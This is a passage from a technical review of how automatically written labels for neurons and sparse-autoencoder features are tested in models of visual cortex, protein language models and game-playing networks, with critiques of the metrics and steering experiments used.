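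Fineness also does not explain why V1 labels succeed at activation but fail at suppression. One of the researchers' suggestions is that a roughly drawn picture may still fall within the wide range of images that suppress a neuron but would miss the narrow range that excites it. That would make suppression easier than activation, the opposite of what they found in V1.

Their other suggestion, that a V1 neuron may go quiet for more reasons than one paragraph can cover, fits better. These reasons may include the wrong angle, spacing or texture, and Karantzas and colleagues did find that the pictures that suppress V1 neurons vary in all these ways. But for 281 of 315 neurons, the pictures that suppressed a neuron most were still significantly more alike than random pictures, so there was usually something in common to describe.

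### What a strong response leaves open

A picture generated from the label "eyes" may strongly activate a neuron because the neuron responds to any dark spot on a lighter background. The label would then be too narrow, and generated pictures would not reveal the mistake. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million pictures activate a neuron above its 95th percentile, and the label is based on 15 of them. The rest might show eyes, buttons, coins or something quite different. Checking whether a sample of them fits the label would measure precision, which the study does not report.

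Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may not work as well as the original 15, even if they reach the top 5%. They did not compare the two sets directly, and they claim only that the labels are sufficient to produce extreme responses.

Random pictures may also be a weak baseline. Karantzas and colleagues found that pictures that strongly activate one neuron are more likely than random pictures to strongly activate others in the same area, even in a different monkey. Some of the 96.1% could therefore reflect pictures that strongly activate V4 neurons in general. Swapping labels between neurons would test this. If pictures made from a stripe neuron's label activated the eye neuron almost as strongly as pictures made from its own label, the eye neuron's label would contain little specific to that neuron.

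The suppressing labels provide some evidence of selectivity, since they describe pictures that reduce the neuron's activity. But those pictures come from the opposite extreme of its response range and may have nothing in common with an eye. Near misses, such as an eye with its highlight removed or a dark button on pale cloth, would be more informative. Klotz and colleagues used edited pairs of this kind for image networks, and a digital twin could process them just as easily.

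### Is the twin a fair substitute for the cell?

All the responses in these results are predictions made by the twins. A twin that just meets the cut-off of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's average response across pictures, though most twins do better. Lad and colleagues say that they kept only well-predicted neurons and that experiments on living animals have confirmed the predictions of similar twins, but they call direct tests on the animals an essential next step.

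The main experiment they cite is in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, by Willeke and colleagues. The team used a twin to design the most exciting image for individual V4 neurons, then showed the images to a monkey while recording from the same neurons. The designed images drove the neurons more strongly than matched natural ones. However, the test covered only 55 neurons. The twin also used only one kind of network, ResNet-50, so according to the published reviews, the preferences it found might partly reflect ResNet-50 rather than the neurons.

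Karantzas and colleagues addressed this doubt by training a second V4 twin, with a different design, entirely on the recordings. The two twins' predictions agreed on which pictures were extreme. They also checked the twins against the recorded responses to test images. In neurons with graded responses, the picture with the lowest predicted response tended to produce firing below baseline. Experiments on living animals have mostly confirmed predictions about excitation, and very few have tested suppression. Twins that agree on responses may also still differ internally. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of twins of mouse V1, found that prediction accuracy does not fully characterise what a twin represents.

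Shared bias could also affect the results, because the V4 twin is built on a network trained on ImageNet, the screening pictures come from ImageNet, and Gemini and Imagen have probably learned from similar photographs. Lad and colleagues point out that random ImageNet pictures do much worse when passed through the same twin, so shared bias alone cannot explain the result. This shows that the labels contain information about each neuron's twin, but not that the real neuron would respond the same way. The researchers also say the rates apply only to ImageNet-like pictures until someone repeats the study with other material.

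Research on human brain scans shows how much the last step can matter. The scans measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) used a language model to describe which phrases activate a voxel, *BrainSCUBA* (2023) and *LaVCa* (2025) wrote captions for voxels that respond to pictures, and *BrainExplore* (2025) described thousands of patterns across the cortex. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), Antonello, Singh and colleagues tested their descriptions with new scans. They fitted predictive models to three people's responses to spoken stories, wrote a short label for each of 17 voxels per person, and had a language model write new stories in which each paragraph matched one label. The same people then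 read these stories during a second scan. Activity rose in 41 of the 51 voxels compared with paragraphs written for other voxels, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated maximum for most voxels was 0.4 to 0.7. The researchers traced the failures mainly to the predictive models, because the paragraphs fitted their labels and generally raised the models' predictions. If they had tested the paragraphs only on the models, as Lad and colleagues tested only on the twin, most of the ten failures would probably have counted as successes.

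## Protein models: labels written from sequences and database entries

Protein features can often be checked against independent records, which don't exist for V4 neurons. Biologists have spent decades recording which amino acids form binding sites, zinc fingers and other known structures, and researchers can compare these annotations with a feature's activations position by position. However, the language models that label protein features are usually given the same annotations, so a label may describe a protein's database entry better than it describes the feature.

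### Protein language models and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings, much as text models learn from sentences. Most interpretability research on them uses ESM-2, a family of models from Meta. ESM-2 models learn to predict hidden amino acids, about 15% of each sequence, from the rest. This teaches them some biology because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) explain in *From conservation scores to language models* that the surviving sequences therefore reflect which amino acids a protein needs. The smallest ESM-2 model has 8 million parameters and six layers, each representing every amino acid as a list of 320 numbers.

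The annotations come mainly from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. Some parts of an entry, such as the name, family and description of function, apply to the whole protein. Others apply to specific positions. For example, an entry might mark amino acids 30 to 52 as a zinc finger, a small structure held together by a zinc atom.

### Matching features to known concepts

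For InterPLM, Simon and Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model. They converted the position-specific annotations of 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins into 433 concepts, each of which either applies to a given amino acid or does not. For each feature-concept pair, they tried five cut-offs for deciding when the feature fires and kept the one with the highest F1 score. A pair counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

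In the best layer for each, 2,548 SAE features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons. The SAE features covered 143 different concepts and the neurons covered 15. The neurons are the 320 numbers in each layer's list, and the SAE has 32 times as many features, so more of them could match. About 25% of SAE features and 14% of neurons matched in those layers, which is a smaller gap than in the raw counts.

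A large dictionary alone does not produce such matches, though. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new features responded to a single type of amino acid, so a feature for glycine can come from the input alone. But none of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. A feature for zinc fingers therefore depends on what ESM-2 has learned.

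The size of the advantage over neurons also depends on the measure. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, looked for the best single detector of each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that an amino acid inside the concept activates the detector more than one outside it. In the smallest ESM-2 model, InterPLM's features averaged 0.845 and the 320 numbers averaged 0.833. Neurons in ESM-2's feedforward blocks, which Simon and Zou did not test, averaged 0.877. In the 650-million-parameter version, the SAE features averaged 0.872 and these neurons averaged 0.850. When a concept is rare, AUC penalises false alarms much less than F1 does, which probably helps the neurons.

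Hinjos and Urcelay also found that an SAE often spreads a concept over several features. They trained another network on ESM-2's activations, and its best single unit beat the best single SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts. For 94 of those 104, a combination of up to 20 SAE features matched the single unit. A label for one of those features would describe only part of how the SAE represents the concept.

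InterPLM later appeared in *Nature Methods*. In the abstract of the revised preprint, Simon and Zou report "thousands" of features per layer and "hundreds" of concepts, without exact counts. They add that the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model captures substantially more concepts than the smallest one.

### When a feature is narrower than its label

InterPLM calculates F1 scores with an unusual definition of recall. Feature f/7653, mentioned earlier for its perfect precision but recall of 0.011, shows why. It fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, the long working part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. With ordinary recall, its F1 would be 0.022, far too low for a match.

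Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

$$\text{domain-adjusted recall} = \frac{\text{domains in which the feature fires at least once}}{\text{all domains}}$$

The feature fires in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set, so its domain-adjusted recall is 1, and so is its F1.

This is a reasonable way to check whether a feature can find a type of domain, but it does not show that the domain's name describes where the feature fires. A simulator given only the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" would predict activity across the whole domain. In a large collection where such domains are rare, the correlation between that prediction and the real activations would be about 0.1. The adjusted score therefore does not detect labels that are too broad, which is the error that the extra-labels test imitates.

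F1 penalises features that are broader than their label. InterPLM reports three similar features that all match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria. One fires almost only on these barrels and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two also fire on different kinds of beta barrel and score 0.793 and 0.611.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) show in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that features with the same domain label can respond to different parts of that domain. They trained their own SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 model and compared the features with annotations from InterPro, which combines several databases of protein families and domains. Four features received the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". One fires on the beginning and end of a helix-rich region within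 the domain, another on the middle of that region, a third on the connecting parts and the fourth on a later helix-rich region. These features mostly have no active positions in common on the proteins that activate them.

To separate such features automatically, Setlur and colleagues describe the shape of the chain around each amino acid with 44 numbers, including its curvature, its twist and how many other parts of the protein lie nearby. A classifier then learns to predict from these numbers where a feature fires. In layer 4, it did significantly better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for position-specific InterPro labels. But among the features that passed this test, the area under the precision-recall curve (about 0.01 by chance) was below 0.3 for 82% and above 0.6 for only 6%. The shape of the chain thus separates many features that share a name, but it is far from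 a complete description of most features.

### Labels written by Claude

Swiss-Prot concepts match fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across all layers. Simon and Zou wanted a method that could also describe the rest, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write labels for 1,200 randomly selected features.

For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins. About ten activated the feature strongly, two came from each lower tenth of the activation range, and ten were random proteins that did not activate it. Each row gave the protein's sequence, most of its Swiss-Prot entry, the feature's highest activation in that protein, and the positions and amino acids where the feature was active. Claude then wrote a detailed description of the feature and a one-sentence summary.

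In the test, Claude received the detailed description and a new set of proteins, again with their database entries but without activations. It predicted the highest activation anywhere in each protein's chain. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72.

| What the feature responds to, according to Claude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The Nudix box motif of Nudix enzymes, especially the residues that bind metal ions | 0.98 |
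| Conserved elements of bacterial outer-membrane barrels, near binding sites | 0.85 |
| Conserved hydrophobic residues in the catalytic regions of N-acetyltransferases | 0.83 |
| Glycine, alanine and proline where glycosyltransferases bind sugar-nucleotides | 0.80 |
| Outer loops of TonB-dependent transporters that bind their cargo | 0.73 |

All of these labels refer to positions within the protein, but the test measures only which proteins activate the feature and how strongly. The last label is for the feature that matched TonB-dependent beta barrels with an F1 of 0.998. Claude attributes its activity to loops, while the database match is to the whole barrel domain. If the feature fires only on loops inside the annotated domain, both labels can be correct and Claude's is more informative, but if it fires on the walls of the barrel, Claude is wrong. Neither score can distinguish these cases,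 because the test uses a single number per protein and the F1 requires only one active position per domain.

The choice of features and proteins also affects the median. Simon and Zou left out features for which they could not find 20 proteins in the top 30% of the activation range, which excluded the rarest features. The non-activating proteins were chosen at random, so few were probably close relatives of the activating ones. A label that names a whole enzyme family could therefore score well even if the feature fires on only one branch of it.

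One of the weaker results is for a feature that responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids. The structure occurs in proteins with very different functions, and Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it. Claude identified the structure, but its predictions for new proteins were less accurate. Simon and Zou suggest that the lack of annotations and the variety of proteins may explain this. The label appears to be right, so the difficulty is probably in recognising the structure in a new protein whose entry doesn't mention it.

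Simon and Zou also found a correlation of only 0.11 between how well Claude's label for a feature did and how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They take this as a sign that Claude can describe features whether or not annotations exist for them. But the 433 concepts left out the protein's name, family, function and catalytic activity, all of which Claude saw. A feature can therefore match none of the concepts and still fire on proteins whose entries have much in common, so the low correlation does not show that Claude could have described the features without the database.

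Gujral, Bafna and colleagues also combined SAEs with Claude in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025). According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, Claude added annotations such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. MIT News reports that the features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. A protein model could plausibly learn these categories, but a labeller that relies on protein names and families would also tend to produce labels of this kind.

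### A label for every neuron

In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) labelled ESM-2's neurons directly, without training an SAE. They labelled every neuron in three versions of the model, with 8 million, 35 million and 3 billion parameters. They took 500,000 proteins from UniProt and recorded how strongly each whole protein activated each neuron. They supplemented the database entries with calculated properties, such as length, molecular weight, electric charge and the GRAVY score. The GRAVY score is the average hydrophobicity of a protein's amino acids and is negative for proteins that mix well with water.

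The explainer, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano, received the most activating proteins with their entries and calculated properties. It wrote several candidate labels for each neuron, each one sentence long and limited to one or two traits that the proteins shared. These are some of the results:

| Layer and neuron | Label |
|---|---|
| 0, 160 | secreted proteins with low to negative GRAVY scores |
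| 1, 323 | flagellin proteins involved in bacterial flagellum structure |
| 7, 467 | proteins with tryptophan synthase activity and negative GRAVY scores |
| 11, 473 | chloroplastic proteins involved in RNA binding and processing |

Two of the four labels mention negative GRAVY scores. The explainer, GPT-4.1-nano, may have copied the phrase from its instructions, which gave "Strongly activates for proteins with negative gravy scores" as one of three example answers. Negative scores are also common among ordinary proteins, but the explainer could not have detected this because it received no contrastive examples.

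To choose among the candidate labels, Banerjee and colleagues trained a simulator. They fine-tuned Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, to predict a neuron's activation on a protein as a whole number from 0 to 10. For each neuron, they kept the label that led to the predictions most correlated with the real activations on new proteins. They do not report any of these correlations, so it is unknown how well the chosen labels performed.

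High correlations would also have been difficult to interpret. The simulator received the label, the sequence, the protein's database features and the neuron's identification number. If its training data included the same neurons, it could have learned to associate each number with that neuron's activation pattern and predicted activations without using the label. Replacing each label with one from a different neuron, while keeping the number unchanged, would show how much the label contributed.

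The same uncertainty affects what the study infers from the labels. Words for simple properties such as charge are most common in early layers, and words for functions such as DNA repair are more common in late ones. The word "hands", from the structure called an EF hand, appears among the labels for the largest model but not the smallest. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn finer details, but the largest model also has far more neurons, so a rare word has more chances to appear. The trend across layers is harder to dismiss because the same explainer labelled every layer, but it shows only that the proteins that activate the neurons differ between layers in ways that their database entries reflect.

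### The feature or the database entry?

ESM-2 receives only a string of amino acids, so a neuron labeled "chloroplastic proteins" must respond to something in the sequence that often occurs in such proteins. But the explainer and the simulator can read the protein's cellular location from its database entry, so the label can predict activations well without describing the sequence pattern that causes them.

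Suppose a neuron fires on a short pattern common in chloroplast proteins and is labeled "chloroplast proteins". The simulator would then use the database entry to predict whether the neuron fires.

| Test protein | Has the pattern | Entry says chloroplast | Real activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural chloroplast protein | yes | yes | 9 | 9 |
| Natural protein from elsewhere | no | no | 0 | 0 |
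| Chloroplast protein with the pattern mutated | no | yes | 0 | 9 |
| Unannotated protein with the pattern | yes | no | 9 | 0 |

The correlation is perfect for the two natural, annotated proteins but zero for all four proteins together. Neither Simon and Zou nor Banerjee and colleagues used mutated proteins or withheld the database entries, so their tests resemble the first two rows.

The problem is less serious for protein family names. Biologists assign proteins to families largely by comparing sequences, so a family name is a fair shorthand for a set of sequence patterns. Labels that give a location in the cell or a role in DNA replication are further removed from the model's input. Simon and Zou also prompted Claude to mention the amino acids and annotations near the active positions. This ties its labels more closely to the sequence than those of Banerjee and colleagues, whose explainer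 was not given the positions where the neuron fired.

Mutation experiments can provide the third row of the table. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many versions of a protein, usually changing one amino acid in each, and measure how well they work. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with SAE features matched to annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". A protein loses more function when a mutation pushes one of these features below its normal activation at more positions. The activations therefore contain information about function that a database entry could not supply, since a mutation doesn't change the entry. These labels came from matching annotations, so the result doesn't show whether labels written by a language model would predict the changes.

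The fourth row covers unannotated proteins. Setlur and colleagues applied their shape classifiers to 50,000 protein families known mainly from DNA in environmental samples, most without useful database labels. The descriptions still worked without a database entry for 376 features in layer 4, or about 4%, each with a median area under the precision-recall curve above 0.5.

The developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, found an SAE feature associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, ran a similar test of this feature on new genomes. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it produced background noise or fired elsewhere. After nearby activations were grouped, the feature's average Matthews correlation with the true regions was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a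 classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The label "prophage" is thus informative on average but unreliable for some genomes.

Missing database annotations can also make a feature's measured precision too low. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activates the Nudix feature but has no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro does list a Nudix motif in that protein, so the apparent false positive was a gap in Swiss-Prot. A public review of their preprint raises the question of whether BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, would also have found the missing annotation. If so, the example still supports the label, but biologists could have found the annotation more easily without the feature.

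For newer protein models, language models have labelled whole dictionaries of features. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* provides agent-written descriptions of the features in an SAE for ESMC, a 6-billion-parameter model. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 agents labelled all 16,384 features. The researchers used the features to predict which of 161 classes of reaction an enzyme catalyses, with 79% accuracy when they recorded only which features were most active. The classifier did not use the labels, so its accuracy does not measure their quality.

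Hu and colleagues then found that the labels of the most informative features made biochemical sense. The best feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, has a label about the geometry of a catalytic site found in many of them. But its mutual information with the enzyme class is only 0.025, whereas identifying hydrolases perfectly would require at least 0.5. The feature presumably responds either to a small subset of hydrolases or to something only loosely connected with them. The label does not show which, even though it fits a textbook description of the whole class.

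### Steering as a test of labels

A newly generated sequence has no database entry, so researchers can use it to test a label without relying on descriptions of existing proteins. The label "zinc finger", for example, passes the test if the model generates a zinc finger when researchers activate the feature.

Three InterPLM features fire on sequences in which every third amino acid is glycine, as in collagen. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then raised these features' activations on the visible glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued in steps of three and faded around the fifth hidden position. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers raised their activations.

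Claude described one of the three features as responding to conserved glycines, especially in the repeats of collagen and in motifs that bind the molecule GTP. Steering revealed that the repeats are three amino acids apart, a detail missing from Claude's label. However, Simon and Zou tested only a few, rather simple sequences.

Banerjee and colleagues used labels to choose which neurons to steer. For a target such as high molecular weight, a language model read each neuron's label and answered true or false to whether the neuron would be useful. They then started with a random sequence, hid some of its amino acids, multiplied the chosen neurons' activations by one number and added another, and had ESM-2 fill in the hidden amino acids. They repeated this many times and kept the sequence with the highest activation.

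Steering towards high and low molecular weight, GRAVY score and instability moved the sequences in opposite directions. Steering randomly chosen neurons without these labels produced no such trend. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the labels contain information about the neurons.

The results changed when the steering used negative multipliers and added negative numbers. The effect on GRAVY score reversed, as the labels would suggest, while instability showed no clear direction. Negative steering of the "low" neurons raised molecular weight, as expected, but so did negative steering of the "high" neurons. Part of the problem may be that the label and the test concern different things. Among natural proteins, molecular weight depends mostly on length. The steering procedure replaces amino acids without changing the length, so the weight can rise only if heavier amino acids replace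 lighter ones.

A rise in both cases also suggests that the intervention increases the weight whichever neurons it involves. To separate this from a real effect, Hinjos and Urcelay subtract the change produced by steering down from the change produced by steering up. If steering up adds 300 units of weight and steering down adds 200, the difference is 100, and the other 200 are a side effect. A real direction produces changes with opposite signs and therefore a large difference. In their experiments on hydrophobicity, charge and instability, which used directions calculated from sets of proteins instead of labelled neurons, simple steering up and down gave barely different results except at the highest strength. Correcting the altered activations towards realistic values made the difference clear.

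Structures are harder to steer than average properties. Hinjos and Urcelay also raised the activations of single SAE features. For each structure, they used the feature with the highest F1 against Swiss-Prot annotations. The table compares the results with those for labelled neurons.

| Target structure | Banerjee and colleagues: neurons chosen by label | Hinjos and Urcelay: best-matching SAE feature |
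|---|---|---|
| Helix | five helices covering 34% of the protein, plus three strands | consistent improvement |
| Beta strand | four strands, plus one helix | fewer with the correction |
| Coiled coil | not tested | apparent gain came from ordinary helices |
| Zinc finger | one correct motif in 100 sequences | none |

One zinc finger in 100 sequences is weak evidence. The motif requires two cysteines and two histidines, separated by any of nine combinations of gaps. If all 20 amino acids were equally likely, about a quarter of random batches of 100 sequences, each 75 amino acids long, would contain at least one such motif. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often the motif appears when they steer random neurons. Cysteine and histidine are less common in natural proteins, which makes a chance hit less likely, but steering may have made them more common. One of the near misses contained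 HCCCCACACF. The neurons may have increased the amount of cysteine without controlling how the amino acids were arranged.

The generated proteins would also be unlikely to fold. Banerjee and colleagues calculated folding energies of about 100 kilocalories per mole for the helix protein, 113 for the strand protein and 172 for the zinc finger protein, and they give 5 to 15 as the typical range. Favourable interactions count as negative in their calculation, so a large positive total means that the folded shape is unstable. A zinc finger protein that cannot fold would not work, even with the right amino acids in the right positions.

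Steering a correctly labelled feature could still produce an unstable protein, because the rewriting itself can impair folding. Hinjos and Urcelay predicted the structure of every protein they generated and found that repeated rewriting drove them to a similar, mediocre folding confidence, whatever protein they started with. The more of a sequence the procedure rewrote, the worse it folded.

A failure to produce the labelled structure also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The zinc finger feature that never produced a zinc finger still detected them with an F1 of 0.907, and by a more sensitive measure the generated sequences had become somewhat more like zinc fingers. Hinjos and Urcelay point out that the best feature for recognising a structure need not be the best for creating it. They also think helices were easier to produce because each part of a helix depends mostly on nearby amino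 acids, whereas the other structures require distant parts of the chain to fit together.

Switching off a feature while the model processes a natural protein avoids some of these difficulties, because the protein already contains the structure. Setlur and colleagues did this with features that their shape classifiers could predict, one at a time, and checked ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. For one feature, linked to contacts between distant parts of the chain, the predictions changed steadily as the researchers reduced its activation. They then switched off 200 features across 947 proteins. For many of these features, the predicted contacts changed as their geometric descriptions implied, and by more than when the researchers switched off control features that fire equally rarely.

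The same experiment could test labels written in words. If a feature is labelled "zinc finger", removing it should make ESM-2 worse at predicting hidden amino acids inside zinc fingers, and should affect predictions at other metal-binding sites much less. If predictions get equally worse at both, "metal-binding site" would be the better label.

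## Chess, Othello and Go networks: labels checked by rules in code

A short program can check whether a knight is on f3 in millions of chess positions without an error. By contrast, checking whether part of a protein is a zinc finger depends on a database that may have gaps, and checking whether a photograph shows a bird depends on raters who make mistakes. If a researcher can write the label of a chess feature as such a program, the program's answers replace the simulator's predictions, so simulator errors can no longer explain a low score.

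A program can also search for positions where the label is true but the feature is inactive, which random sampling tends to miss. This only works for labels precise enough to program, and much of what players say about a position is too vague.

### Board-state properties

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used such programs to compare SAEs on two small language models, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. The chess model reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It never receives a picture of the board, but earlier research had shown that its activations contain the positions of the pieces.

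A board-state property is a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. The researchers defined one for every kind of piece on every square, which makes 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether there is a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). Their coverage score measures how well the SAE's features match the properties on the list:

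$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F1(i, t, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, and feature $i$ counts as firing when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Coverage is the average, over all properties, of the highest F1 score that any feature reaches. If the best features for three properties have F1 scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, coverage is 0.6.

A second score measures how well the features together reveal the whole board. The researchers used 1,000 games to find the features that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as true whenever one of its features fired, then compared the resulting board with the real one. The summary *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives F1 scores of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read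 one property from all of a layer's activations, scored higher, so the SAEs had probably lost some of what the networks represent.

To compute either score, researchers take a list of concepts and search for features that match them. A labeller works in the opposite direction, from a feature to a concept. A feature that matches nothing on the list gets no label, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a network that imitates human chess players, still used this approach, choosing its SAEs by how well their best features matched 93 labelled chess concepts.

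A label can also match a board-state property perfectly and still be wrong about what the feature responds to. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that had passed as detectors of check, meaning an attack on the king. Some responded only to certain kinds of check. One fired on checks from a knight, and another on checks from a rook or queen to the side of the king.

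Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, because the moves already determine whether the king is in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted it, the 30 features almost never fired, so they evidently depended on the sign. No rule computed from the board could have revealed this, because every check in the recorded games is marked with the sign. Without the sign, the network's move was still legal about 60% of the time, down from nearly 100%, so some information about the check remained elsewhere in the network.

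### The words of Go commentators

Some concepts that players use are hard to program. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human commentary to look for such concepts in two Go networks. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move, with 458,182 comments in the 9,524 games on full-size boards. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control.

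They also wrote rules for four board patterns, such as a "wall", which is four adjacent stones of one colour in a row. They did not attempt rules for vaguer concepts such as "sente", which roughly means having the initiative. The table gives the AUC of the probes; random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Network trained on human games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
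| Four patterns defined by rules (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "fuseki", the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "atari", a threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "up", towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Atari is easy to define, but it is hard to predict whether a comment will use the word. Reviewers often leave it out because both players can see the threat, and they also mention things that never happened on the board. Comments are therefore a poor record of which concepts apply to a position, and the networks may represent atari much better than the score of 0.73 suggests.

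The Go terms were significantly more predictable than the control words, but a high score for a term does not always mean that the network represents the concept. Reviewers use "fuseki" near the start of a game, so a probe could predict it from the number of stones on the board. One control word, "opponents", reached 0.85 and 0.89. Tomlin and colleagues also found that the rule-based patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the terms from later ones. They take this to suggest that commentary describes more abstract concepts.

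### Rule-checked features in Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues report the most detailed test of individual labels in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. Its network takes the board directly as input and computes activations for each of the 64 squares. Without searching ahead, the network won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

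The researchers used two variants of the SAE. A transcoder reproduces what a layer computes with a few active features, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. Lorsa does the same for attention, the part of the network that moves information between squares, so each of its features also shows which squares the information came from. Each of 15 layers has 16,384 features of each kind, for a total of nearly half a million.

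People wrote the labels by looking at the squares where a feature was most active and describing what those squares had in common. They then wrote a rule to match each description, and a program applied it to up to 1,000 activations per feature from randomly chosen positions. A feature counted as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum. The paper lists 21 features. The F1 scores in this selection are calculated from the published precision and recall.

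| The feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| an opponent's piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| the square to which Leela wants to move a piece | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| a square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
| a rook or queen that the player will lose because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |
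| squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% | 0.16 |

The label "opponent's knight" is exactly right but the least informative, because the feature is in the first layer and Leela's input already records which piece stands on each square.

The last feature never fires on a square of the wrong colour, but it is inactive on more than nine in ten squares of the right colour. Half of all squares have the right colour, so the label would predict activity on 32 squares in every position. That prediction would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the feature's firing, so the label is missing a condition. The paper's illustration shows the feature active on all squares of the king's colour at once. If that is typical, the feature is active in roughly one position in twelve, and the missing condition concerns the position as a whole.

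Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are too coarse for features covering only part of a concept. The feature for the square a piece will leave, which has a recall of 1.7%, is probably an example. SAE features for proteins also often cover only part of a concept.

About a third of the squares on which the checkmate feature fires are not places where the queen or rook can give mate. Its precision of 64.5% is still far above chance, because squares where mate is possible are rare, but either the label is partly wrong or the feature is noisy. The researchers suspect noise, because a yes-or-no rule counts a weak activation on an irrelevant square as a full error. Raising the cut-off from 10% to, say, 50% of the maximum activation would help to decide. If precision barely improved, the label would be at fault.

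Writing a label as a rule can also introduce mistakes, and a program tests only the rule, not whether it matches the label. One label describes squares that the opponent's rook defends along its row, but the printed rule names the opponent's knight, which cannot defend along a row. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported precision is 99.3%.

Steering supports some of these labels. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's own pawn from g2 raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the "own pawn" feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%, as expected if the rest of the network uses the feature to detect the pawn. Copying the rook-defence feature's activation onto h7 instead lowered the probability to 9.3%. This also fits the label, because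 a rook defending h7 could recapture the queen.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were looking at.

| Kind of feature | Consistency of activations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The sparse features made much more sense to the players than neurons did, even though the features seemed more complex. Lorsa features might have scored higher if the players had seen the squares the information came from, which the researchers hid to keep the comparison blind. Consistency, like precision, doesn't account for the cases a feature misses, so the feature for the king's colour could look perfectly consistent even if it missed many.

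### Letting a program find the rule

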